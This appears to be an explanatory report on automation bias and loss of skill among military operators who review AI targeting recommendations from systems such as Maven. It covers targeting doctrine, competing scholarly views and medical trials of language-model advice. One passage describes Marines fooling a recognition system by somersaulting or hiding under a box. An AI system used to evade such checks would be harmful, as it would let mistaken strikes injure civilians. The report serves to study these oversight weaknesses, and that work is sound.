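# Automation bias and loss of skill among military operators who rely on algorithmic recommendations

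## How software recommendations enter decisions to use force

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, ranking the targets and matching a weapon or other response to each. Armed forces have used computers for parts of this work for decades. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends a judgement or action, which a person may accept or reject. Older examples are simple. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) mention programs that use an aircraft's fuel and speed to calculate how far it can fly. Such programs follow fixed rules and always give the same answer for the same input. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and it is often hard to trace how they get from input to output.

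The newer systems also influence more of the decision. Some propose targets, rank them and suggest how to strike them, while a person formally decides. That person still works as a check only if he or she notices wrong recommendations and, after years with the software, still knows how to test them. Here, "operator" means anyone in the chain who acts on a recommendation or reviews it, whether an analyst, a member of a weapons crew, a legal adviser or a commander. Nadibaidze and colleagues use the term "decision support" with some reluctance, because it presumes that the software helps these people, and sometimes it may not.

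### The path of one target

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes the US targeting cycle in six phases, from the commander's objectives to the assessment of the strike. Staffs may carry out some of the steps at the same time.

The warehouse starts as a database record. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), an instruction on the minimum content of such records, calls for an identifying number, a location and a code for the function the place performs. Only the office responsible for an official entry can change it; everyone else has to send in a request. Analysts then open an electronic target folder, which draws on the record, and add what the warehouse does for the enemy, what they expect to follow from hitting it, what stands nearby and where their information came from. Any mistake in the record carries over into the work based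 on it. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, US Central Command found in a preliminary assessment that out-of-date intelligence maps were behind the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, though he adds that it is unclear whether AI played any part. The Joint Chiefs had already warned, in a bold-type passage highlighted by Aftergood (2016) in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, that careless target development can do strategic harm to the United States and its allies.

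The next step may be target vetting, which means checking the intelligence behind a proposed target before anyone approves it for attack. Vetting is optional under the 2018 doctrine. The commander starts it for targets that are at high risk of being mischaracterised or that may serve both civilian and military purposes. The intelligence agencies reply, but their replies do not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target, saying it would strain the agencies and take attention away from the risky cases.

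The 2016 standards include a made-up example of such replies. The Central Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency concur, and the National Security Agency abstains. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and imagery, concurs but comments that a patch marked "Unidentified Area" on a 2008 graphic is really a recreation area, and that the folder should list it among the things a strike might harm. This small correction is a fair example of the skill in question, because someone would have to look at the image again instead of trusting the label.

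In the next step, validation, a board or similar body checks that attacking the warehouse would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when and how it may fire. Military lawyers (judge advocates) advise on the law and the rules. If the warehouse passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if an attack must meet special conditions. A separate no-strike list holds hospitals, schools, religious sites and other protected places.

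Specialists then work out which weapon would be suitable, and trained staff estimate the likely harm to civilians and their property. Under doctrine, that estimate cannot be the only basis for the decision, and some cases with high estimates go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The joint force commander approves, rejects or amends the list of priorities. By then, target staff have condensed the folder into a much shorter brief, and the commander normally hears a summary of the whole plan. Orders then go out to the units. During execution, the force is supposed to confirm that the target is what the folder describes and that the reasons for hitting it still hold. The cycle ends with an assessment of the damage, which may lead to a new cycle.

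This slower process is called deliberate targeting. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, reserves the term dynamic targeting for targets that staff identify too late to include in the plan. The two differ in timing, and a fixed building can fall under either. Dynamic targeting consists of finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing, usually within the current 24-hour period, so staff have much less time to answer the same questions about the warehouse.

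### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented system of the new kind is the US military's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to have software sort through drone footage. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor.

US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 separate data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. These sources include satellite pictures, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. Image-recognition models search the pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, and a person is supposed to confirm or correct the label. The user can then select the object and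 see a ranked list of aircraft or other units that could strike it, compared by distance, fuel and time to strike. The order to strike goes out through the same screen. Users can also use a large language model to ask questions in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. That model has so far been Anthropic's Claude, though the Pentagon moved in 2026 to drop the company. Klare writes that after an attack, the combined system can go through the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

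Software now has a role at nearly every stage of targeting the warehouse. It can make the first detection, keep the lists, propose the weapon, carry the request up the chain of command and store the damage report. Vetting, legal advice and approval are still officially human tasks, but the people who perform them increasingly look at information that software has put together.

The most quoted figure about Maven comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Probasco reported that roughly 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, had matched the performance of a time-critical targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the American campaign that began in 2003. The result comes from an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco's team watched one exercise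 and interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, but did not name the people they quoted. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but she compared numbers of staff, not time.

The figure comes from an exercise, in which no real town was at risk, and "performance" can mean speed and volume without covering how many bad target nominations the cell caught. The comparison also depends on what the 2,000 people were doing. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that before such software people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data. If that is about right, most of the work saved is drudgery that nobody needs to keep. But analysts probably did some of their noticing that two sources disagreed while gathering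 the data.

Probasco reports that Army leaders want firing units to make a thousand good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people split them evenly, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention. CSIS asserts that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgement, but its explainer relies partly on unpublished Palantir documents and gives no error rate, only counts of users, data sources and targets.

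Maven is now standard equipment in the US military. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and in March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg wrote that it would become a program of record, with a permanent line in the Pentagon's budget. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Other armed forces have their own systems, including Ukraine's Delta and Kropyva and Israel's Gospel and Lavender.

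### What can go wrong between a person and a recommendation

Automation bias means relying on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking for oneself. For example, an analyst shows automation bias if software marks a lorry as a missile launcher and she confirms it without opening a second image that would settle the question. This is true even if the lorry turns out to be a launcher, because she did not check. Simple software can also lead to automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how trust in a faulty accounting system at the British Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters.

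Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when an air defence crew fires at a friendly aircraft because the system has labelled it hostile. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no alert, as when a watch officer lets through a drone that the system did not flag.

People can also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, by rejecting an algorithm's recommendation that is at least as reliable as the alternative. For example, a commander might dismiss a well-tested program's warning that a building is a clinic and rely instead on a staff officer's less reliable guess.

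Ideally, operators would have calibrated trust, relying on a system more or less according to its accuracy in the case at hand. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed that an algorithm did worse when the weather changed and reported the problem to its developers. Relying on it less in that weather until it was fixed would be calibrated trust. This is difficult because operators have to judge each case, and a system's overall accuracy doesn't show which recommendations are wrong. Suppose a system is right 90 times in 100. An operator who accepts every recommendation accepts ten errors. A second operator, wanting to look independent, rejects ten recommendations at random, which on average means rejecting nine correct ones and one error. The second operator's rejection rate looks healthier, but their judgement is worse. How often people agree with a system is therefore weak evidence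 of whether they are checking it.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita trace over-reliance to the user's experience and confidence, the system's design and how it presents information, and the organisation's training and rules. Time pressure, workload and stress can increase over-reliance or, in some circumstances, reduce it.

Deskilling is a slower process, in which people lose an ability because a system now does the work. Some writers apply the same idea to ethical judgement and call it moral deskilling. An imagery analyst has lost a skill if, after five years of confirming the software's labels, they can no longer tell a decoy launcher from a real one by eye. A recruit who joined after the software arrived and never learned to spot a decoy may do just as badly when the software fails, but has not been deskilled. To show loss, a researcher has to measure the same people before and after, or at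 least compare them with similar people who kept working by hand. To show that newcomers never acquire the skill, a researcher has to compare cohorts trained with and without the system. The remedies differ too, since the veteran needs practice and the recruit needs teaching. An armed force could also overlook the recruits' lack of skill for years if enough veterans remain on shift to cover for it.

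Automation bias and deskilling can worsen each other, but either can occur alone. A highly skilled analyst may accept recommendations without checking them, and an analyst who checks every recommendation may no longer be able to tell good ones from bad.

### Why the evidence comes from aviation and medicine

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin describe behavioural research on automation bias in military settings as limited, and there are even fewer measurements of skill loss among military operators. Pilots and doctors have worked with automated advice for longer, and researchers can often score their decisions as right or wrong. For example, an experimenter can make an instrument fail in a flight simulator and see whether the crew notices, and a biopsy can show whether a radiologist should have trusted the software's reading of a scan. Pilots and doctors are also trained professionals whose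 mistakes can kill people, so they are a better stand-in for officers than students taking an online survey.

The most obvious limit of the comparison is that, unlike a tumour, a military target may try to deceive the sensor. The 2018 doctrine treats camouflage, use of terrain and control of radio emissions as standard countermeasures that a target may have. An accuracy figure from testing may no longer hold once an enemy learns which features the software uses to identify targets, and an operator who has correctly learned to trust the system can then be misled by relying on it.

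Military operators also get poorer feedback than pilots and doctors do. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that a target's function, unlike its appearance, is often hard to discern because nobody can observe it directly. A picture taken after a strike can show that a warehouse was destroyed but may not show whether it ever held missile parts. If the staff rejected the warehouse as a target, they may never find out whether they were right. Pilots and doctors do not always learn of their errors either, but an operator who rarely learns the outcome has little basis for judging how far to trust the software. Over-reliance could therefore well be worse in the military than the civilian studies suggest.

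Much of the civilian research is on one person or a small crew using one machine, whereas analysts, lawyers and commanders review a planned military target before anyone fires. Several reviewers may catch errors that a lone pilot would miss, but each may also assume that someone else has checked. We cannot tell from studies of individuals which of these happens.

Secrecy makes it hard to determine how software recommendations enter decisions to use force. Probasco withheld details of Maven because the system is in operational use, and Nadibaidze and colleagues note that without privileged access it is difficult to establish what part a decision-support system played in any particular use of force. Findings from cockpits and clinics can show that skilled, careful people make a certain kind of mistake and which conditions make it more common, but not how often a targeting cell makes it. The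 records that might show this are mostly classified.

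## Three views of where the danger lies

Most of the records are classified, so people who study these systems rely on the same few public facts, and they reach different conclusions. Some expect the human approver to end up accepting recommendations with little scrutiny (the rubber-stamp view). Others think trained operators are warier of machines than the critics suppose, and that a good system makes fewer mistakes than a tired officer (the wary-operator view). A third group would look at superiors rather than the operator, because superiors have already determined the pace of work, the staffing and the quality of the data (the organisational view). The views overlap, and several writers hold parts of more than one.

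### The rubber-stamp view

The classic statement of this view is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about operators in the process industries, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge observed that engineers automate a plant because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong, and she argued that automation makes people worse at both.

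Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent years only watching may handle the controls like a beginner. He also knows less about what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to step in suddenly can't do that. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the job requires more skill than normal work.

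Bainbridge thought the ability to diagnose faults fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and they build working knowledge of a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. She noted some concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Vigilance experiments found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

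Bainbridge's more serious irony concerns the monitoring of automated decisions, which she called "an impossible task". An organisation brings in a computer because it decides faster than a person, takes more into account and applies its criteria more precisely. A person therefore cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the organisation automated the decision because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear how far that judgement can be trusted.

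How much of this applies to targeting is debatable. The half-hour limit does not apply directly to an analyst who confirms labels, because new cases keep arriving. Bainbridge's point about checking also concerned decisions that engineers can fully specify in advance, and they cannot do that for deciding whether a warehouse holds missile parts. An analyst can sometimes test such a claim without redoing the computer's work, by opening another image or asking someone who knows the area. Her argument is strongest where the analyst has no independent source and sees only what the software has assembled, such as one ranking drawn from dozens of data feeds.

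Bainbridge had only a few early studies to go on. By 2010 there were many more experiments, and in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) tried to explain them with a single account based on attention. When several tasks compete for their attention, people shift it away from the one a machine seems to be handling. They found this in experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not eliminate it.

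*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes the conditions that make the problem worse on this account. Bias tends to rise when an aid recommends a specific action instead of just supporting the person's analysis, and when it doesn't show a confidence level for each case. How people share responsibility for the task also matters. A targeting cell can easily meet several of these conditions, though a system that shows a confidence level beside each target would avoid one of them.

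Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, an operator follows the system without checking readily available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the operator has seen the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. Attention explains the weak form well. It explains less of the strong form, which seems to require the operator to believe that the system is more likely to be right.

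The attention account also helps explain why people rely more uncritically on aids that are steadily accurate. In experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, people missed more of an automated system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. If the last 300 checks turned up nothing, it is reasonable to spend the next minute on something else.

### What better software does to review

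A hypothetical example shows why this finding matters. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 90 per cent are right. Reviewers who are used to finding mistakes catch 80 per cent of the 100 errors, so 20 get through. An upgrade then raises accuracy to 98 per cent, which leaves 20 errors, but the reviewers have relaxed and catch only 20 per cent of them, so 16 get through.

The upgrade has helped, even though the review has almost stopped working. Even without reviewers, the force would let through 20 errors, no more than before the upgrade. Someone who cares only about results might reasonably end the analysis there.

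A small change could erase this gain, though. If accuracy in the field is 97.5 per cent instead of 98, there are 25 errors and the reviewers catch five, so 20 get through, as many as before the upgrade. Commanders could also erase the gain by asking the faster system for 1,250 recommendations instead of 1,000. And if accuracy falls back to 90 per cent while the reviewers stay relaxed, 80 errors get through, four times as many as before the upgrade.

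A fall of that kind is plausible when there is an enemy. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, describes a test by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, in which eight Marines tried to get past a system that was supposed to recognise Marines. All eight succeeded, by turning somersaults, hiding under a box or, in one case, pretending to be a fir tree.

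The reviewers in the example might not notice that they had got worse. Before the upgrade they found about one mistake in every 12 or 13 recommendations. Afterwards they found one in 250, which gave them very little practice.

The example leaves out correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly reject, and it treats every error as equally bad. The fall from 80 to 20 per cent is invented. If reviewers still caught 60 per cent of errors after the upgrade, only eight would get through, and the upgrade would be a success. Much of the disagreement between the rubber-stamp and wary-operator views is about how far the share of errors that reviewers catch falls after an upgrade, and no one has published a measurement of this for a real targeting cell.

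Reviewers may also have less to decide than it seems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such systems structure a decision before any person enters it. In their illustration, an analyst learns that a target is about to move and asks the software for new strike options using only the aircraft already overhead. The software returns a plan that uses a munition with a larger blast radius, along with a new estimate of civilian harm. The officers then weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes. They make a real decision, but the software wrote the options and supplied the estimate. An officer is more likely to reject a bad option on the screen than to think of a good one the software left out.

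Legal scholars have taken up the rubber-stamp view because the law of war places duties on the people who plan and decide an attack, including a duty to do what is feasible to verify the target. Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo have argued that the speed and scale of these systems make it harder for people to use real judgement in carrying out such duties. Ingvild Bode, who co-wrote *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, has argued from the history of air defence that forces can come to see a shrinking human role as normal.

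### Moral deskilling

Reviewers have to judge whether a strike is justified as well as spot factual errors. A warehouse may hold missile parts, but someone still has to decide whether destroying it is worth the likely deaths next door. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, argued that automation could also erode the capacity for this kind of judgement.

Vallor's argument starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtue through repeated practice. People become honest by telling the truth, at first by following someone else's example, and in time they also learn whom to tell, when and how. Vallor calls this practical know-how moral skill. It does not make someone virtuous, since a person can know what is right and not do it, but a well-meaning person without it will often get things wrong. If machines take over the tasks in which soldiers practise using force ethically,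 soldiers may lose the skill or never acquire it. She thought the risk would remain even with a human "on the loop", supervising the system and able to step in.

Vallor worried about damage to ideals such as courage and compassion, as well as about individual mistakes. In her view, these ideals help to separate soldiers from mercenaries and criminals, restrain what soldiers do to civilians and sometimes to each other, and let a society welcome its soldiers home. She did not claim that the damage had already happened. She noted that computers had freed many workers for harder and more interesting tasks, and she treated the effect of any particular technology as an empirical question.

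Her main examples were drones, armed robots and cyber weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026), by Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, applies the idea to decision-support systems. They argue that deferring is a habit, so a staff that routinely accepts recommendations is training itself to accept them, even if the recommendations are excellent. But they also say that a commander who routinely ignores useful tools may lack prudence. They describe how Israeli forces used AI to speed up targeting in Gaza, but explicitly make no claim about whether the leaders involved lost any moral skill.

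In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) argues that Vallor has put the problem in the wrong place. In a later paper that he quotes, she wrote that soldiers can acquire virtues like courage only in war, not in a classroom or even a simulator. Hovd replies that most modern soldiers see too little war to form their character there. He adds that if only war taught people to judge war, it would be hard to see how civilians in Congress could oversee an army.

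Hovd takes up one of Vallor's own examples, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson, who landed between advancing US troops and fleeing Vietnamese villagers during the My Lai massacre of 1968. Hovd points to Thompson's life before the war, which included a church, the Boy Scouts and a family that valued integrity and denounced racism. If these formed Thompson's character, Hovd asks, why couldn't someone like him also supervise machines well? He concludes that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what a military institution is able to do than by stunting the character of its members.

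Hovd seems right that moral character does not begin with military service, but the example of Thompson also counts against Hovd's argument. Thompson acted when he realised that a massacre was taking place, and he realised it because he was there. An analyst with the same character, looking at yellow boxes on a screen, might never find out that there was anything to stop. *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, an article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, raises further objections, questioning whether deskilling is the right concept and arguing that the debate has confused "the warrior" with "the soldier".

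### The wary-operator view

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, argues that legal and ethical scholars lack evidence from targeting for their claim about automation bias, but have repeated it so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom. In his view they overlook algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust machines, which he thinks is common when the stakes are high. He and two colleagues found no automation bias in an experiment on strike approvals, though he stresses that it is a single study with clear limitations.

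Bainbridge's own paper contains some older evidence on his side. She quotes a 1972 observation that operators let the computer do most of the work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy, which is roughly the opposite of what the attention account would predict. She also knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual. And she cites a study in which computer advice made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had the extra work of checking the computer.

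Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn give a reason to expect trained people to do better than the public. In an earlier survey experiment, they found over-reliance mainly among people who knew a little about AI, and less among those who knew a lot. Military operators could presumably learn enough to join the second group. But Parasuraman and Manzey worry about operators who have used one system for three years and found it nearly always right, which is different from knowing how AI works.

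The other half of the wary-operator view is that the people whom the software assists or replaces make many mistakes. Crootof discusses a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and an August 2021 strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. In both cases, she writes, operators read ambiguous information as evidence that they were attacking a legitimate target. She also cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. If software could prevent a good share of such mistakes, it could save lives even if people reviewed its recommendations rather poorly.

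Aids may also help most where people are busiest. Bainbridge cites research in which people did better by hand when controlling a single simple process, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. A targeting cell in the first days of a war is much more like the busy cockpit.

Kahn (2025) goes further in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* and argues that human control can make things worse. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the US Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the stick, though they watch closely and remain responsible. The flight computer sets the angle better than even an elite pilot can, and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

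The example shows that more human control isn't always safer, but a catapult launch is very different from targeting. The manoeuvre is much the same each time, engineers can test it repeatedly, the result is clear within seconds, and no adversary is trying to deceive the system. Kahn doesn't claim that targeting is equally safe to hand over to machines. She ranks automation bias as the chief danger when people and machines work together, so she belongs only partly to this camp.

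Her history of bombing supports a more general argument that losing an old skill is harmless if the new division of labour performs better. In the Second World War, bombardiers used the Norden bombsight, a mechanical aid, to work out when to release their bombs. By the Vietnam War, crews could mark a target with a laser, and from the late 1990s they could fit a guidance kit to an ordinary bomb and enter coordinates. Hardly anyone thinks today's crews should practise with the bombsight. Kahn hopes AI will likewise free people from technical detail and give them more time for larger questions, including whether a strike is legal. If that happened, operators would get more practice in moral judgement, and Vallor's worry would be mistaken.

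The argument works well for skills that the system fully replaces, but less well for skills that people need in order to check the system or carry on without it. An operator can notice that the coordinates point to a school without knowing how to do a bombardier's calculations. But an analyst who can no longer tell a decoy launcher from a real one has lost the skill that made their review useful.

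A defender could reply that the same person need not do both jobs. Test engineers could measure the software's accuracy, and a small team could re-examine a random sample of its recommendations by hand. This seems a good reply, provided the force actually makes these checks and continues them after the enemy adapts. To show that the loss of skill is harmless, one would have to compare the old and new arrangements under a range of conditions, including when sensors are failing or the enemy has found a trick.

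Shereshevsky sees a more profound risk in the number of targets these systems can produce, even if every recommendation is correct. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armed forces have often held back, sometimes because they lacked the capacity to attack everything. He and Yuval Shany argue that decision-support systems remove much of that limit. In his illustration, a human staff finds 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system produces 50 a day. The result could be enormous destruction without any reviewer making a legal mistake. He admits that this argument is theoretical, and that a state set on widespread destruction might have pursued it without the software, as far as its staff could manage.

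### The organisational view

On the organisational view, choices made above the targeting cell matter more than any bias or loss of skill in the operator. Commanders and governments decide whether to attack 50 targets a day, how many people will review those targets, and what data the reviewers will have.

Crootof, a law professor, argues that the Pentagon's process for selecting targets was to blame for the strike on the Iranian school, whether or not AI played a part. In August 2022 the Pentagon published a plan to reduce civilian harm, then hired about 166 people and set up offices to carry it out. According to Crootof, the department under Pete Hegseth scrapped the policies, eliminated the jobs and closed the offices. She adds that protecting civilians need not make a force less effective, because in special operations the share of successful missions rose as the rate of civilian harm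 fell. But better intelligence might explain both trends.

Her two Afghan cases show that American targeting could fail badly even when AI wasn't involved, but not that the closed offices would have prevented the strike in Iran. Crootof describes the strike as just the kind of mistake those offices existed to prevent, which is plausible, but she was writing before the official investigation had finished.

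She also agrees with much of the rubber-stamp view. She accepts that automation bias is real and says that putting a human in the loop "is not a solution". She differs in thinking that good design can reduce most of these problems, and that an armed force that leaves them in place has therefore chosen to do so.

Time is the clearest example. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if operators had no reasonable chance to verify a recommendation, the resulting deaths are due to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not automation bias. Two officers might each approve a target in 20 seconds, one because he didn't bother to use the ten minutes he had, and the other because he had 300 targets to clear before dawn. The log would show the same time for both, but more training would help only the first officer, because the second needs colleagues or fewer targets.

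Bad data can mislead an operator just as easily. If an old database entry still lists a building as a barracks, a diligent analyst may check the target folder against the database and wrongly take their agreement as confirmation, when someone simply copied one from the other. Teams can have the same problem. Five reviewers who look at the same screen provide much less protection than five independent reviewers would, especially if the senior officer speaks first. Organisations can counter this by giving someone access to different sources and the job of arguing against the recommendation.

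Procurement and written rules come earlier still. Crootof points out that US military contractors are protected from product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, does not cover software that only makes recommendations. They want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement and to require careful review of every AI-generated target at every stage. Without more staff, though, the review requirement might backfire, since each reviewer would have more approvals to give in the same hours.

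Hovd's account of ethical deskilling fits here. After an armed force closes the offices that worked on civilian harm, fewer of its officers have the time, data or authority to act on their decency, and the institution becomes less able to behave well even if the officers are as decent as before. Kahn is more hopeful about institutions. She thinks armed forces could manage these risks better than private companies do, because they control their own training, doctrine and how thoroughly they test equipment. Crootof would probably agree that armed forces could do better.

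The organisational view is weak because it can explain almost any error. There is always a superior who could have allowed more time or bought better software. To be useful, the view has to make predictions that could fail. One is that a well-staffed unit should let through far fewer errors than a poorly staffed unit with the same software. If it did no better, the trouble would lie in how people deal with machines, and reorganising the staff would not fix it.

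### Where the views part

The three views disagree most basically about whether operators accept wrong advice. On the rubber-stamp view, operators, including experts, often accept it, and do so more often when the system is usually right. Shereshevsky would expect trained people to hesitate, especially when many civilians are at risk. On the organisational view, whether operators accept wrong advice should depend on how much time and information they have. An experiment on this needs a comparison group that gets the same wrong advice from a person, because officers also accept bad advice from colleagues.

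Whether operators lose the skill to catch errors is a separate question. Bainbridge's argument implies that veterans slowly lose it, recruits never learn it, and nobody notices until the system fails. Someone on the wary-operator side could accept all this and still predict fewer errors overall, so testing skill alone would not settle their dispute. Researchers would also have to measure how people and software perform together, including when the software goes wrong. If the organisational view is right, skill should fade mostly where commanders stop paying for practice. Bainbridge similarly suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

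Rejection rates can't show whether review works in real operations, so someone would have to audit approved targets afterwards. If the rubber-stamp view is right, the audit would find many errors that a reviewer could have caught with the evidence at hand. If most of the errors instead came from data that no reviewer had the means or time to question, that would favour the organisational view. Finding few errors of either kind, and fewer than human staffs made before, would support the wary-operator view.

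The three views also imply different remedies. If attention is the problem, telling people to be careful will do little, and the software has to change. Bainbridge suggested that where people must monitor a computer's decisions, the computer should work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Shereshevsky's results suggest an easier remedy, since more detailed information removed the difference in how his participants treated human and machine advice. Crootof would start with the process and the people who run it, and on her view a training course for operators would achieve less than hoped if everything around them stayed the same.

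Finally, they disagree about who can fairly be blamed. If checking the machine is impossible, it seems unfair to punish the person who failed to do it. But Jovchevski and colleagues liken not looking at evidence within reach to negligence, and they think an operator who sees contrary evidence and defers anyway has failed in a duty to exercise judgement. On the wary-operator view, the approver seems more like any other officer who made a real choice, and Kahn expects armed forces to write rules assigning responsibility, as they do for ships that run aground. Crootof considers responsibility above the operator, but finds that the law often offers little help there. She thinks nobody should be criminally liable if nobody acted wilfully, which may leave the families of people killed by accident with no legal remedy. She wants a separate way to compensate them, partly to give the institution a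 reason to avoid another accident.

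## Whether pilots and doctors follow wrong advice

In the 1990s, psychologists planted errors in the automated advice given to people during simulated flights and counted how many followed the wrong advice. Newer studies of doctors who get advice from large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, most closely resemble the use of today's targeting software.

### Doctors advised by a language model

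The best recent test is a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025 and reported in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four doctors, who had all completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate its output critically, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual reference material. The recommendations were free of errors for 22 of the doctors, but for the other 22 the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

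Three physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received which advice. Doctors given error-free advice scored an average of 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 8 to 20. The top choice was the right diagnosis in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

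These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the doctors in the second group still put the right diagnosis first in about 62 per cent of the cases with a planted error. That is a serious drop, but the doctors were far from accepting the advice automatically.

The trial also had no group that worked without AI. Some doctors would have got a hard case wrong on their own, and good advice may have prevented those errors in one group but not in the other. The researchers attributed the drop to automation bias, but the trial can't separate the effect of being misled from the effect of losing good advice.

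Studies that also measured unaided performance suggest that much of the drop in accuracy under wrong advice occurs because the advice misleads people. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes 2023 research by Sarah Jabbour's team at the University of Michigan, in which systematically biased image-reading models lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation in which 223 health professionals were much less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice.

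*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a further trial, using ChatGPT-5.1, in which three of the six recommendations are again wrong. Both groups see the errors but only one gets a nudge to check the recommendations, so the trial tests a remedy and can't show how large the bias is.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered each question without help, which provided a baseline. They then saw the answer of CORA, a program that searches medical texts and cites what it finds. They judged whether the cited sources supported CORA's answer and could change their own. The researchers planted no errors in CORA's answers.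 On the 192 questions that three doctors each rated, CORA was wrong about one time in eight.

With CORA's help, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. Automation bias would appear in the 48 decisions in which the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these and switched to a wrong one in 17. When they thought a cited source supported CORA, they kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 decisions, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support.

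These numbers are small, and the supportive citations were not assigned at random. A doctor who is already half persuaded may read a source generously, and a question that produces a plausible wrong answer with plausible sources may be harder. Considering the citations was still sensible on the whole, since CORA was right on 93 per cent of the questions where most raters saw support and on 66 per cent of the others. But the citations misled the doctors in a minority of cases, and the doctors had no easy way of telling which.

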